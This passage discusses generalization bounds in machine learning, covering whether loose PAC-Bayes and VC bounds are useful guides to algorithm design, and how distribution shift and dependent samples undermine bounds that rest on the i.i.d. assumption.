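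Some evidence suggests that loose bounds lead to useful algorithms. Support vector machines choose the boundary with the largest margin, which Lee and Cherkassky describe as a form of structural risk minimisation. Vorontsov and Ivahnenko's correction for rule learning reduced test error even though it was based on an inflated bound.

But validity alone is not a reason to minimise a bound. A commenter on *The State of Tight Bounds* points out that an error rate is always at most 1 + θ², where θ is any parameter of the model. Minimising this bound sets θ to zero, whatever the data. The same commenter thinks that accepting only tight bounds would go too far, because loose ones have guided the design of successful algorithms. Another objects that almost any preference can be turned into a PAC-Bayes bound, so a bound that favours large margins does not show that they are better than, say, few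 nonzero weights. The reply was that the bound is tight only when the preference suits the data.

Wilson rejects the VC bound as an explanation because its value, 1.18 for the MNIST network, is the same for real and random labels. Bottou's argument does not make that value an explanation. The insight comes from finding out which steps of the proof make the bound so large, so there is none if nobody tries to improve it.

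### Data from a different distribution

All these guarantees rest on the i.i.d. assumption. A tighter bound does not relax it, and a test-set bound depends on it too.

A commenter on *The State of Tight Bounds* gives the example of software for detecting prostate cancer, tested only on men in the United States. Suppose it is wrong for 2% of them and for 20% of patients elsewhere. Testing it on more American patients would bring the bound closer to 2%, but if half of the software's future patients live elsewhere, its error rate will be 11%. The bound doesn't account for the errors elsewhere because it is calculated only from the American data.

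The same commenter warns that several samples from one patient are not independent. In an extreme case, 2,000 samples could be ten identical copies of one sample from each of 200 patients. The effective sample size is then 200, and for d = 50 the VC complexity term rises from 0.370 to 0.895. For a classifier fixed in advance, the Hoeffding margin rises from 0.027 to 0.087.

Randomly splitting the available data does not reveal whether future cases will differ from those data. Recht and colleagues rebuilt test sets and found that such a difference can arise even when researchers try to repeat the original data collection. Bottou considers gathering representative data the hardest part of building a machine-learning application.
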